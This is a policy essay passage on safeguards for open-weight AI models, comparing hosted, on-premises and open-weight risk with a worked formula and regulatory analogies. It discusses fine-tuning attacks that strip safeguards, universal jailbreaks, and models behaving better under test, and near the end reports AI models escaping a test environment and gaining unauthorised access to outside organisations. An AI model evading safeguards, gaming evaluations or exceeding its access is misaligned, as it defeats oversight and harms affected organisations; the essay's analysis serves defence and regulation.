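The usual benchmark for this kind of knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because it is a multiple-choice test with four options and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and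 reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on scientific texts about the missing subjects. The protection withstood 10,000 training steps (updates of the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either.

This is impressive for a safeguard that attackers can examine freely, but the simulated attacker had a small budget. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. OpenAI's simulated attacker had at least $1 million, though part of the difference is because O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model. They accept that a longer attack would cost little, but argue that good training data would be hard to get. They cite a cost of more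 than $200,000 to create the benchmarks and texts they used. That would deter many amateurs, but not the attacker OpenAI simulated.

The protection also doesn't cover information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a summary of the relevant research with each of 1,000 questions, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such documents itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search for a document could also read it without the model's help, so the uplift may be small. This argument is fair for a single summary, but less convincing for a model that could read hundreds of papers and explain to a novice how they fit together. The filtered models were small and too weak to test this.

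Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues note that some models trained on data without toxic content became easier to manipulate with certain prompts. Hacking ability is probably also hard to filter out, because it relies heavily on ordinary programming skills that customers want.

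A developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence without a test of the result. OpenAI reused an existing filter for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two scored about the same on biology tests, so the cut had no visible effect.

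Work in 2026 has not yet settled whether filtering protects much larger models. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but the three studies they cite for this all date from 2025. They add that researchers still don't know which documents produce which capabilities. A newer idea is to train the model so that dangerous skills sit in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the public release, but researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale. Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is investigating whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Its model Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the company could not simply rely on that paper's results.

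### Safeguards added after training

Developers have to filter training data before the main training run, which is the most expensive part of making a model, so they would like a safeguard they can add to a finished model. Tamper-resistant training aims to make the model hard to retrain for harmful purposes, while unlearning aims to remove knowledge from it.

Most of these methods have failed under modest further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred training steps, often fewer. Tse and colleagues describe research in which unlearning hid dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. They also warn that common evaluations can make these safeguards look more durable than they are.

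Users who mean no harm can also break a model's safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on encyclopedia articles. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident and then publish the modified model.

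Unlike filtering, circuit breaking made models much worse at using dangerous information supplied in the question. Combining the two methods protected against several kinds of attack better than either did alone, but no combination withstood further training and supplied information together. An attacker can use both at once, so this result matters most for estimating the worst version.

Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance. An outcome-based standard could let a developer claim credit for any tamper-resistance method by reporting how much computing power, data and expertise outside testers needed to restore the dangerous capability. If a team with a fixed budget restored it in an afternoon, the safeguard would earn no credit.

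### Release decisions as safeguards

A developer can also reduce the risk by choosing what to publish, when and to whom. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.AI limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed the release of its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls.

Z.AI had reasons for caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (The Fable 5 score comes from a version that passes some requests to a weaker model, so the comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative performance.) GLM-5.3 scored well below both on ExploitBench. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed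 no Chinese developer had previously publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it is not neutral.

The two-week delay gave maintainers time to fix flaws before the release, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit. Z.AI published a register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, but two weeks is short for so many repairs. A delay by itself also prevents little harm. If the public weights would lead to 0.01 expected attacks a year, withholding them for two weeks prevents about 0.0004 expected attacks.

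*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent registration requirements for their most capable hacking models. Z.AI's model card does not report what the two weeks of evaluation found or what result would have stopped the release. Staged release is good evidence of caution, but supporting an equivalence claim would require those results.

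The early stages can show how people try to misuse the model and which safeguards they attack, but not how well the public will be protected once those safeguards are gone.

A gated download lets the developer keep some control for longer if the recipients are few and careful. As with on-premises customers, the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 200 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. Licence terms add little protection against determined users. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A developer that relies on gating should therefore limit the number of recipients and show how each one protects the weights.

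Publishing a smaller or older model is the simplest option and the easiest to support with evidence, because the developer may be able to show that even the worst version is weak. However, a smaller model is easier to run. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, while the larger one needs a specialised chip with 80 gigabytes. The smaller model's *u* is probably lower, but its *N* could be higher. This option may also become less reliable over time. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach High.

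The tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary* could combine these options. In a shorter essay on the same idea, Petropoulos and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models. They suggest that verified users might get the weights of some future models only for approved purposes. They want common standards to set the thresholds.

The scheme fits an outcome-based standard well if each tier requires evidence about the next one. Before moving from an API to a gated download, the developer would have to estimate the chance of a leak. Before publishing the weights, it would need to run worst-case tests and have some reason to believe that any safeguard it relies on survives retraining.

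### Watching what people do with the weights

After release, a developer can still track the public record of its model's downloads and modified copies. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in one month and listed three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones. Petropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of copies of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, and thousands of such copies of other advanced models.

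These counts show how quickly people remove safeguards, which helps in estimating *b* in the first weeks after release, before it approaches 1. They are much less useful for estimating harm, because one company may download a model many times, and a criminal group needs only one copy and has no reason to publish its altered version.

Tse and colleagues list other sources of information. Developers can look for misuse of similar hosted models, share warnings of incidents, or embed a hidden fingerprint in the weights so investigators can recognise later versions of the model. People can remove fingerprints with some effort, and re-uploaded versions often lose the original restrictions on use. Platforms could also check the identity of people who download dangerous models.

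The first evidence will often come from investigators outside the developer. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such findings can show that a developer's estimate was too low, but their absence doesn't confirm the estimate. The findings are most useful for the next release, especially when the new model shares a base with the old one, as GLM-5.3 does with GLM-5.2.

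### Which harms the evidence covers

The evidence an open-weight developer can offer differs greatly between harms.

| Harm | What the developer can show now | What it can't yet show |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with a weak model | Even a specially trained version adds little | How future tools or training methods would change this |
| Biological attack with a strong model | Filtering removed specified knowledge and withstood a stated amount of retraining | That this works in the largest models, or when users supply documents |
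| Cyberattack | How far a specially trained version gets in realistic tests | That any safeguard keeps a capable model's risk low after release |
| Large-scale manipulation | What the model can write or imitate | How many people misuse it, or whether labels on its output survive |
| Accidents | How the released version and popular variants behave | How private variants behave |

For biological attacks, a developer can make a reasonable case for a model that is clearly weak even in its most dangerous version. The case is much harder to make for a model that knows as much virology as an expert, because the developer depends on a safeguard that nobody has publicly tested at that scale.

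Developers can use simulated networks to measure quite precisely how well a model carries out cyberattacks, but they have no safeguard comparable to leaving virology out of the training data that would keep the model useful to programmers. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails on American models blocked its requests. A standard could count such benefits if someone measured them, but they don't reduce how much the same weights help an attacker. For now, a developer whose model can carry out serious attacks may have to keep it on hosted servers, delay releasing the weights or publish a weaker model.

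Ordinary tests of the released model are more informative about accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, than about deliberate attacks, because the total harm from accidents depends mostly on the versions that many people use. Developers should also test the model after adapting it as typical customers would, since retraining for harmless purposes can weaken its safety training. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it does. The lack of evidence is a reason to keep studying the question, but it doesn't give developers a risk estimate to compare with a limit.

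## One limit, three developers: a worked comparison

Suppose a host, an on-premises developer and an open-weight developer each have a model with the same dangerous ability. A regulator limits each model to an average of 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every 1,000 years. All the inputs below are invented, so the results show how the formula *R* = *N* · *b* · *u* + *q* · *M* · *u* treats the three deployments, not how dangerous any real model is.

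Each model has an uplift *u* of 0.001, so its help raises an attacker's chance of success by one in 1,000. If the host's or the on-premises developer's weights leaked, 50 people a year (*M*) would try to misuse them.

| | Hosted | On-premises | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would try to misuse the model in a year (*N*) | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of getting its dangerous help (*b*) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
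| Yearly chance of a leak (*q*) | 0.002 | 0.01 | Already public |
| Risk from users | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Risk from a leak | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | None |
| **Total risk (*R*)** | **0.0006** | **0.001** | **0.05** |
| Highest uplift that meets the limit | 0.0017 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

The host passes with a safety margin of 0.0004. The on-premises developer is exactly at the limit. Only a tenth as many people would try to misuse its model, but they are ten times as likely to get past the safeguards, and a leak is five times as likely.

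Better protection of the weights would reduce the on-premises developer's risk much more than the host's. Halving *q* would lower it by 0.00025, compared with 0.00005 for the host. Without such an improvement, the on-premises developer can't take on more customers. If it has ten similar customers, each contributes 0.0001 to its total risk, and an eleventh would take it over the limit.

The open-weight developer exceeds the limit by a factor of fifty, with an average of one attack every 20 years. It can't lower *b* or choose who downloads the model, so it has to reduce the uplift to 0.00002, a fiftieth of the original figure, which would just meet the limit with no margin.

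The three verdicts differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the estimates. If only five attackers a year had the hardware to run the open-weight model, its risk would still be five times the limit. The host would fail if the true uplift were more than about 1.7 times the estimate, and the on-premises developer would fail if it were even slightly above the estimate. For biological attacks, where estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100, any of the three verdicts could be wrong. The ranking is more reliable, because the open-weight model poses 83 times the host's risk whatever the uplift is.

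### A bypass that everyone can use

The host's *b* of 0.01 holds only if attackers mostly fail to get around its safeguards. If someone posts a method that works for everybody, *b* jumps to 1, and the risk from users rises from 0.0005 attacks a year to 0.05. The extra risk is about 0.000136 a day, so the bypass uses up the host's margin of 0.0004 in about three days. If the bypass kept working for 30 days, the total for the year would be about 0.0047, nearly five times the limit.

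A published calculation gives the host much more time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a limit. Its risk model resembles the formula here, multiplying the expected number of attempts by their average chance of success and the damage each success would do. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to pass the limit. The developer has promised to correct such problems within one month, which would keep the risk below the limit.

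The results differ because the formula counts an attacker as soon as they get the model's help, while the simulated attackers need its help over a long period. Three days is more realistic if attackers can save a few answers and finish the work alone, and three months if they need guidance throughout and lose it when the developer fixes the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. A standard should therefore set a separate repair time for each harm, probably much shorter for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

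A bypass does less damage per day on the on-premises model, because fewer people can use it. But if customers install updates only every six months, it could add 0.00225 attacks before the fix arrives, about as many as a bypass of the hosted model would add in 17 days.

### Five years instead of one

Because a yearly figure doesn't show how long each developer's decision lasts, the next table gives the total risk over five years. The other inputs stay the same, and leaked copies are assumed to stay in circulation. The limit of 0.001 a year allows a total of 0.005.

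| | First year | Five years, model stays on offer | Five years, developer withdraws it after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.0006 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| On-premises | 0.0010 | 0.0099 | 0.0030 |
| Open-weight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The open-weight total is five times the first-year figure whether or not the developer withdraws the model, because people keep their copies. Withdrawal cuts the host's total by three-quarters. It also lowers the on-premises developer's total, but only if customers delete the weights.

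The on-premises developer only just meets the limit in its first year. It exceeds the limit in its second, when the accumulated chance of a leak brings its yearly risk to about 0.0015. The host stays within the limit until the fifth year. A regulator that checked only the year of release would miss both breaches.

The assumption that inputs stay constant is least realistic for *u*. Better defences could make an old model less useful to attackers, while new tools and training methods could make the same weights more dangerous. The five-year totals are therefore better for comparing deployments than for predicting the number of attacks.

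### When an equal open model already exists

Now suppose another developer has already published an equally capable model, and attackers gain nothing from having two. The new release has zero uplift over that model and adds no risk. A marginal limit would let the open-weight developer publish, but a limit on the model's own total risk would still block it at 0.05.

The host's uplift is also zero by this measure, so *R* stays at zero even if the host drops all its safeguards and *b* rises to 1. A regulator that wants hosts to keep their filters would have to doubt, as Williams and colleagues do, that attackers would easily switch to the open model.

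If the rival model is not yet out, the first release meets a marginal limit of 0.001 only if the rival follows within about a week. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models at four to seven months. A lead of that length would add between 0.017 and 0.029 attacks.

The rival would probably be Chinese. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. So under a marginal limit, an American developer's permission to publish could depend on what a company outside the regulator's reach had released the month before.

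### What "no worse than" means

An on-premises developer might claim that its deployment is no worse than the host's. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a new drug that is easier to take works about as well as the standard one. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain that no finite trial can show two treatments to be exactly equal. Researchers instead choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept in exchange for the new drug's advantages.

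Researchers running a non-inferiority trial start by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse than the standard one, whereas in an ordinary trial they assume the two are the same and look for evidence of a difference. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to replace the standard treatment. The researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the new treatment passes only if the unfavourable end of that interval lies within the margin.

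In the example, the regulator could set the margin at 0.0004, the distance between the host's risk and the limit. The on-premises developer's estimated risk is exactly 0.0004 higher than the host's, so any uncertainty would make it fail. If it improved its security and the interval for the difference ran from 0.0001 to 0.0003, it would pass, even though every value in that interval means it poses more risk than the host. Schumi and Wittes describe the same oddity in medicine, where a drug can be both "non-inferior" and inferior. In this kind of test, "no worse than" means "not unacceptably worse than", and the margin is the amount of extra risk the regulator accepts.

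For rare catastrophes, regulators must derive the margin from the risk limit instead of copying it from medicine. According to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, US guidance typically calls for a new drug to preserve at least half of the standard drug's benefit. The host's safeguards reduce the risk posed by users and leaks from about 0.05 to 0.0006. An alternative that preserved half of that reduction would leave a risk of about 0.025, which is 25 times the limit.

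Careless testing also makes non-inferiority easier to show. Schumi and Wittes give the extreme example of a trial that accidentally mixes both treatments equally into both groups. The groups would show no difference, so the new drug would probably pass. Likewise, if testers are too unskilled to break either developer's safeguards, the two will look equally safe. A regulator could guard against this by secretly including a version with a known weakness and discarding the results if the testers fail to find it.

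Comparing each developer with the last one approved would let the risk drift upwards, as it can under a marginal limit. With a margin of 0.0004, if the last developer was approved at 0.001, the next could pass at 0.0014. Medical researchers call this drift "biocreep".

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Suppose testers attack the host's model 300 times and never get dangerous help from it. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of 300 tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the host can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. More generally, *n* tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this rule for side effects that never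 occurred in a trial, since the drug could still cause them.

On paper, this supports the host's *b* of 0.01. The host could pass with fewer tests. If the other inputs are right, it meets the limit as long as *b* is below 0.018, and showing that would take about 167 tests without a failure.

The rule is much less helpful for leaks and attacks, because a clean record is almost no evidence that a developer complies. The host would need 1,500 years without a leak to show from experience alone that its yearly chance of one is below 0.002. Three years without an attack would show only that the rate of attacks is below about one a year, a thousand times the limit.

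The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble actual use. Three hundred variations on one tester's idea aren't independent, and random requests don't resemble a determined attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. The host's failure rate could therefore be far below 1% for random requests and close to 100% for the one method that attackers share.

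More random tests are a poor way to find that method. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calculates that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), whose experiments did not involve language models, deliberate search found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. The rule of three is therefore reasonable for accidents, but its bound means little for misuse unless the testers try as hard as real attackers.

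Clymer and colleagues propose measuring effort instead of counting failures. Their testers record how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer adds this time to the time an attack would otherwise take. Suppose an attack needs 300 requests. An attacker with an unprotected model would make three a day and finish in 100 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 50 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only on day 150. The safeguards prevent attacks by people who would give up before then.

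This is more informative than a pass rate, because it shows what happens when attackers persist. But it depends on how long would-be terrorists persist, which experts have to guess. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and it covers only novices with less than $30,000.

### Equal risk or equal net benefit

The limit in the example lets the host offer a model with 83 times as much uplift as the open-weight developer may publish. Supporters of equal risk can defend this as neutral, since an attack does its victims the same harm if the attacker used a free model. MacCarthy opposes the American exemption for open models on similar grounds. The limit does not single out open weights, because the on-premises developer also fails if it gains an eleventh customer, and the host fails if it leaves a universal bypass open for a week.

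The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) objects that treating open and closed models identically would create paperwork without equal protection. That is a good argument against identical procedures, but a common risk limit requires equal protection and lets the procedures differ.

The better objection is that the limit counts only harm. Drug regulators accept worse side effects from a cancer treatment than from a headache pill because the treatment does more good. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that whether a risk is unacceptable depends on the benefits that come with it. With open weights, users can inspect a model before relying on it, adapt it to their own work and keep their data private without trusting a host's promises. They also depend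 less on a few companies, but a risk limit gives the developer no credit for reducing that dependence. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the open-weight developer Reflection, reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of American businesses' use of AI through APIs.

On this view, the regulator should require equal net benefit, so an open model may pose more risk if it does enough additional good. If an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion a year from the open-weight model and $60 million from the hosted one. Publishing the weights would then have to produce $4.94 billion more in benefits each year, which a widely used free model might well achieve. If an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage, the required benefit rises to $49.4 billion. The decision therefore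 depends on a damage figure that nobody can observe in advance and on benefits that are hard to price. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical decisions, partly because it struggles with public goods and with harms that are hard to measure.

A host could also use the net-benefit rule to argue that its customers' gain from looser filters outweighed the expected damage from additional attacks. It could support this argument with sales figures, and because these undervalue free models, the rule could end up favouring hosted models.

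Any limit above zero already reflects a judgement about benefits, as supporters of net benefit can point out, since nobody would accept a risk of mass death from a useless product. This is a reason to consider the benefits of openness when choosing the limit, but it doesn't justify letting each developer exceed the limit by claiming unusual benefits. The AI Frontiers commentary would restrict open models only on confident evidence of serious risk, but for a catastrophic attack such evidence might arrive only after the release had become irreversible. The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release.

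The benefits at stake are also smaller than the model's total benefits, because the developer can often release it another way. Tse and colleagues note that vetted access and controlled downloads preserve many of the advantages of openness. A bank can buy an on-premises model, but activists who oppose authoritarian governments may have no such alternative, and Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as essential to them.

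But those activists don't need a model that can help make a biological weapon. If a developer can remove that ability and leave the rest intact, the activists lose little under a strict limit on biological risk. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, makes the same distinction when he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", although his company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and would benefit if its rivals had to hold back their best ones. Hacking is a harder case, because a limit that keeps hacking skills out of open models would also deny those skills to defenders who can't afford a hosted model or aren't allowed to send their data to one. A regulator should consider that loss when it sets the limit for cyberattacks.

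## Who judges a claim of equivalence, and what happens when it fails

A regulator that lets developers choose their safeguards needs a procedure for approving those choices and for withdrawing approval. AI has no such procedure yet, but aviation, shipping and rail do.

### How American aviation approves an alternative

Under section 21.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an aircraft design that breaks a safety rule can still win approval if other features "provide an equivalent level of safety". The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, set out the procedure in a 2014 order:

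1. The manufacturer asks the certification office handling its project for a finding of equivalence, and supplies the data.
2. The office writes an issue paper, which records the manufacturer's position and the FAA's.
3. A separate office, which is responsible for standards, compares the paper with similar ones from other projects, so that two manufacturers don't get different answers to the same question.
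4. The FAA and the manufacturer try to agree on the final requirements. If they can't, the FAA writes the conclusion itself.
5. The FAA drafts a memorandum that explains why the manufacturer needs the finding, names the rule, describes the feature that breaks it, lists the compensating features, explains why they are equivalent and gives the certification office's recommendation.
6. The standards office signs the memorandum before the FAA approves the design. The FAA then publishes it, without trade secrets.

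If the manufacturer doesn't meet the requirements in the issue paper, the FAA withholds its approval. The agency can reopen the paper when someone identifies a new issue. A manufacturer that wants to keep arguing must present new information or a new proposal. The FAA's *Order 8100.20* adds milestones for resolving disputes and a right of appeal.

For example, a rule required the Boeing 787's wing flap lever to sit behind the throttles, but Boeing had put it to their right. In its *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006), the FAA reasoned that the rule was meant to stop pilots from using the wrong lever by mistake. Boeing's layout separated the levers sideways by more than the required minimum, and pilots had to lift the flap lever before they could move it. Earlier Boeing models with a similar layout had flown more than 480 million hours without a reported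 problem. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of reported problems below about one in 160 million hours. No AI safeguard has a comparable record, and a clean record with pilots trying to fly safely would be poor evidence about people trying to cause harm.

Another finding for the 787 is closer to the claims AI developers might make. The rules allowed ten seconds for opening a large emergency door and six for inflating its escape slide, but Boeing expected its slides to need longer than six. FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005) allowed slower slides provided the door and slide together were ready within ten seconds. The slide could miss its own limit because the exit as a whole would be at least as fast. An open-weight developer makes the same kind of argument when it offers filtered training data in place of output filters.

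Boeing based its request on similar findings for versions of the 767 and 777, so each exception helped to justify the next. When a regulator keeps getting the same request, it can change the rule instead. AIN, an aviation news outlet, describes proposed rules for cabin pressure at high-altitude airports that would spare the FAA from deciding each case separately.

For commercial space launches, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equivalent level of safety* (2020) requires applicants to demonstrate equivalence "clearly and convincingly". They can use this route to propose different methods, but not to replace the limits on public risk. An AI standard should make the same distinction, because a developer that could set its own risk limit wouldn't need to show equivalence.

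### Ships and trains

Shipbuilders can propose alternatives to many rules in SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea. The *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (2013), from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, describe two ways to justify an alternative. The builder can compare the design with existing ones, or estimate its risk and compare the estimate with a general risk limit. The maritime authority of the country where the ship is registered judges the claim. It can approve a preliminary design with conditions, ask for more tests, or end the process if the design misses the agreed criteria.

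These guidelines treat proven technology as new when someone uses it in a new environment. By that definition, data filtering that worked in a model with 6.9 billion parameters would count as new in a model a hundred times larger.

IMO also warns that authorities normally shouldn't allow an operational measure to replace a design measure. A regulator that followed this advice would be wary of an on-premises developer that offers a contract clause instead of sealed hardware. It would also have to be wary of hosts that offer monitoring and account bans instead of leaving virology out of the training data, since monitoring and bans depend on staff and procedures, while leaving out the data is a design measure.

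The ship carries a copy of the approved documents. According to the US Coast Guard's *MSC Guidelines for the Review of Regulation 38*, these include the critical design assumptions, so an inspector can check years later whether they still hold.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, a company that wants to make a significant change to the EU railway system can compare the new system with a reference system already in use. The reference system must have an acceptable safety record, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions, operating conditions and environment. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that it is at least as safe. The developer of an open-weight model could hardly use a hosted model as the reference, because the operating conditions are so different. The developer would have to estimate the risk directly, which the regulation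 also permits.

The company decides whether a change is significant partly by considering whether it could monitor the change afterwards and go back to the old system. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither, so a rail regulator would probably treat the release as highly significant.

An independent assessor then checks the company's work. The EU's railway agency, ERA, explains that assessors need accreditation or official recognition, and its *AsBo Recommendation For Use Nr 02* (2023) gives them a common template for their reports. The company may reject the assessor's conclusions but must justify this in writing. New trains also need official authorisation before they enter service.

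The three industries have five elements in common, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI has only some of them.

| Element | US aviation | Shipping | EU rail | EU Code for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named requirement | The rule that the design breaks | The treaty rule that the design breaks | The hazards that the reference system covers | Clear only for weight security |
| Stated objective | The purpose of the rule | Agreed performance criteria | At least the reference system's safety | A level of risk that each developer sets |
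| Compensating features | In the FAA's memorandum | In documents on the ship | In a hazard record | In the developer's report |
| Written finding | Public memorandum | Approval certificate | Assessor's report | None from the AI Office |
| Power to refuse | FAA | The ship's national authority | The authorising body, for new trains | AI Office, but release doesn't need its approval |

The lack of a written finding matters most. An AI developer can claim equivalence, publish the weights and never learn whether the regulator agreed, and other developers have no decision to learn from. *Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.675*, from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, illustrates a more open approach. EASA normally puts important findings to a panel of experts and to the public for at least three weeks. AI developers would object to publishing details that help attackers, but the FAA's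 memoranda show that a regulator can explain a decision without revealing sensitive details.

### Leaky homes in New Zealand

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with required results. For example, outside walls had to keep out water that could damage the building. Builders could follow a published method or propose their own to the local council or a private certifier.

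Many chose smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, with no gap for water to drain away. From 1998 they could also use untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet. A 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers report for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

The required result was sensible, but nobody had a reliable test of whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for decades. Builders could hire the certifiers who judged their work. The rot took years to appear, and by then thousands of homes had the same defect. Builders' freedom to choose their methods was only part of the cause, since a published standard allowed the untreated timber.

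AI evaluations have similar weaknesses. The Code's phrase "sufficiently robust" gives an evaluator little to measure, and developers choose their own evaluators. A flaw in a popular safeguard would also affect every model that relies on it. New Zealand could have limited the damage by first allowing the new walls on only a few hundred homes and inspecting them for several years. An AI regulator could likewise approve an untested safeguard for a hosted model or a small gated release, and accept it for public weights only after outsiders have had time to attack it.

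### Cars that passed the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests but exceeded the legal limit on the road, because their software detected test conditions and reduced the pollution controls at other times. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from two Volkswagen models as they were driven. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The US Environmental Protection Agency later put emissions at up to 40 times the limit, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

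AI models can behave better in tests than in real use, even if nobody intends it, because they increasingly distinguish between the two, as Bengio and colleagues reported. A developer could also give evaluators a better-protected version than its customers get. After the diesel scandal, in which cars detected lab tests and lowered their emissions, the EU added tests on real roads. The equivalent for a hosted model is to test the live service through ordinary accounts that the host can't identify as the evaluators'.

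Anyone can calculate a digital fingerprint of an open-weight model's published file and confirm that it is the version the evaluators tested, whereas a host can change its model or filters without telling anyone. A matching fingerprint doesn't rule out that the model behaves differently when it is being tested, but outsiders can keep examining the same file for as long as they like.

### What the AI Office can do

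The EU's AI Office comes closest to an aviation authority for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases".

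The Office began by sending questions to more than 30 developers, some about safety and others about copyright. The Commission confirmed this on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, which could alert it to a failed safeguard that a developer has not reported.

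Other requests concerned two incidents from the summer. During an internal test, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, how the companies changed their safety practices in response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

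A regulator should ask the same questions when it reopens an equivalence claim. The OpenAI incident also shows a gap in comparisons between deployments. It happened during testing, before the stage at which a developer chooses whether to host a model or publish it, so a claim about only the released model would not cover it.

The Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, roughly one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Only some of those companies have models with systemic risk, but a thorough attack on a single model's safeguards can take thousands of hours. The Office will therefore have to rely heavily on tests run by others.

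### Evaluators outside and inside the companies

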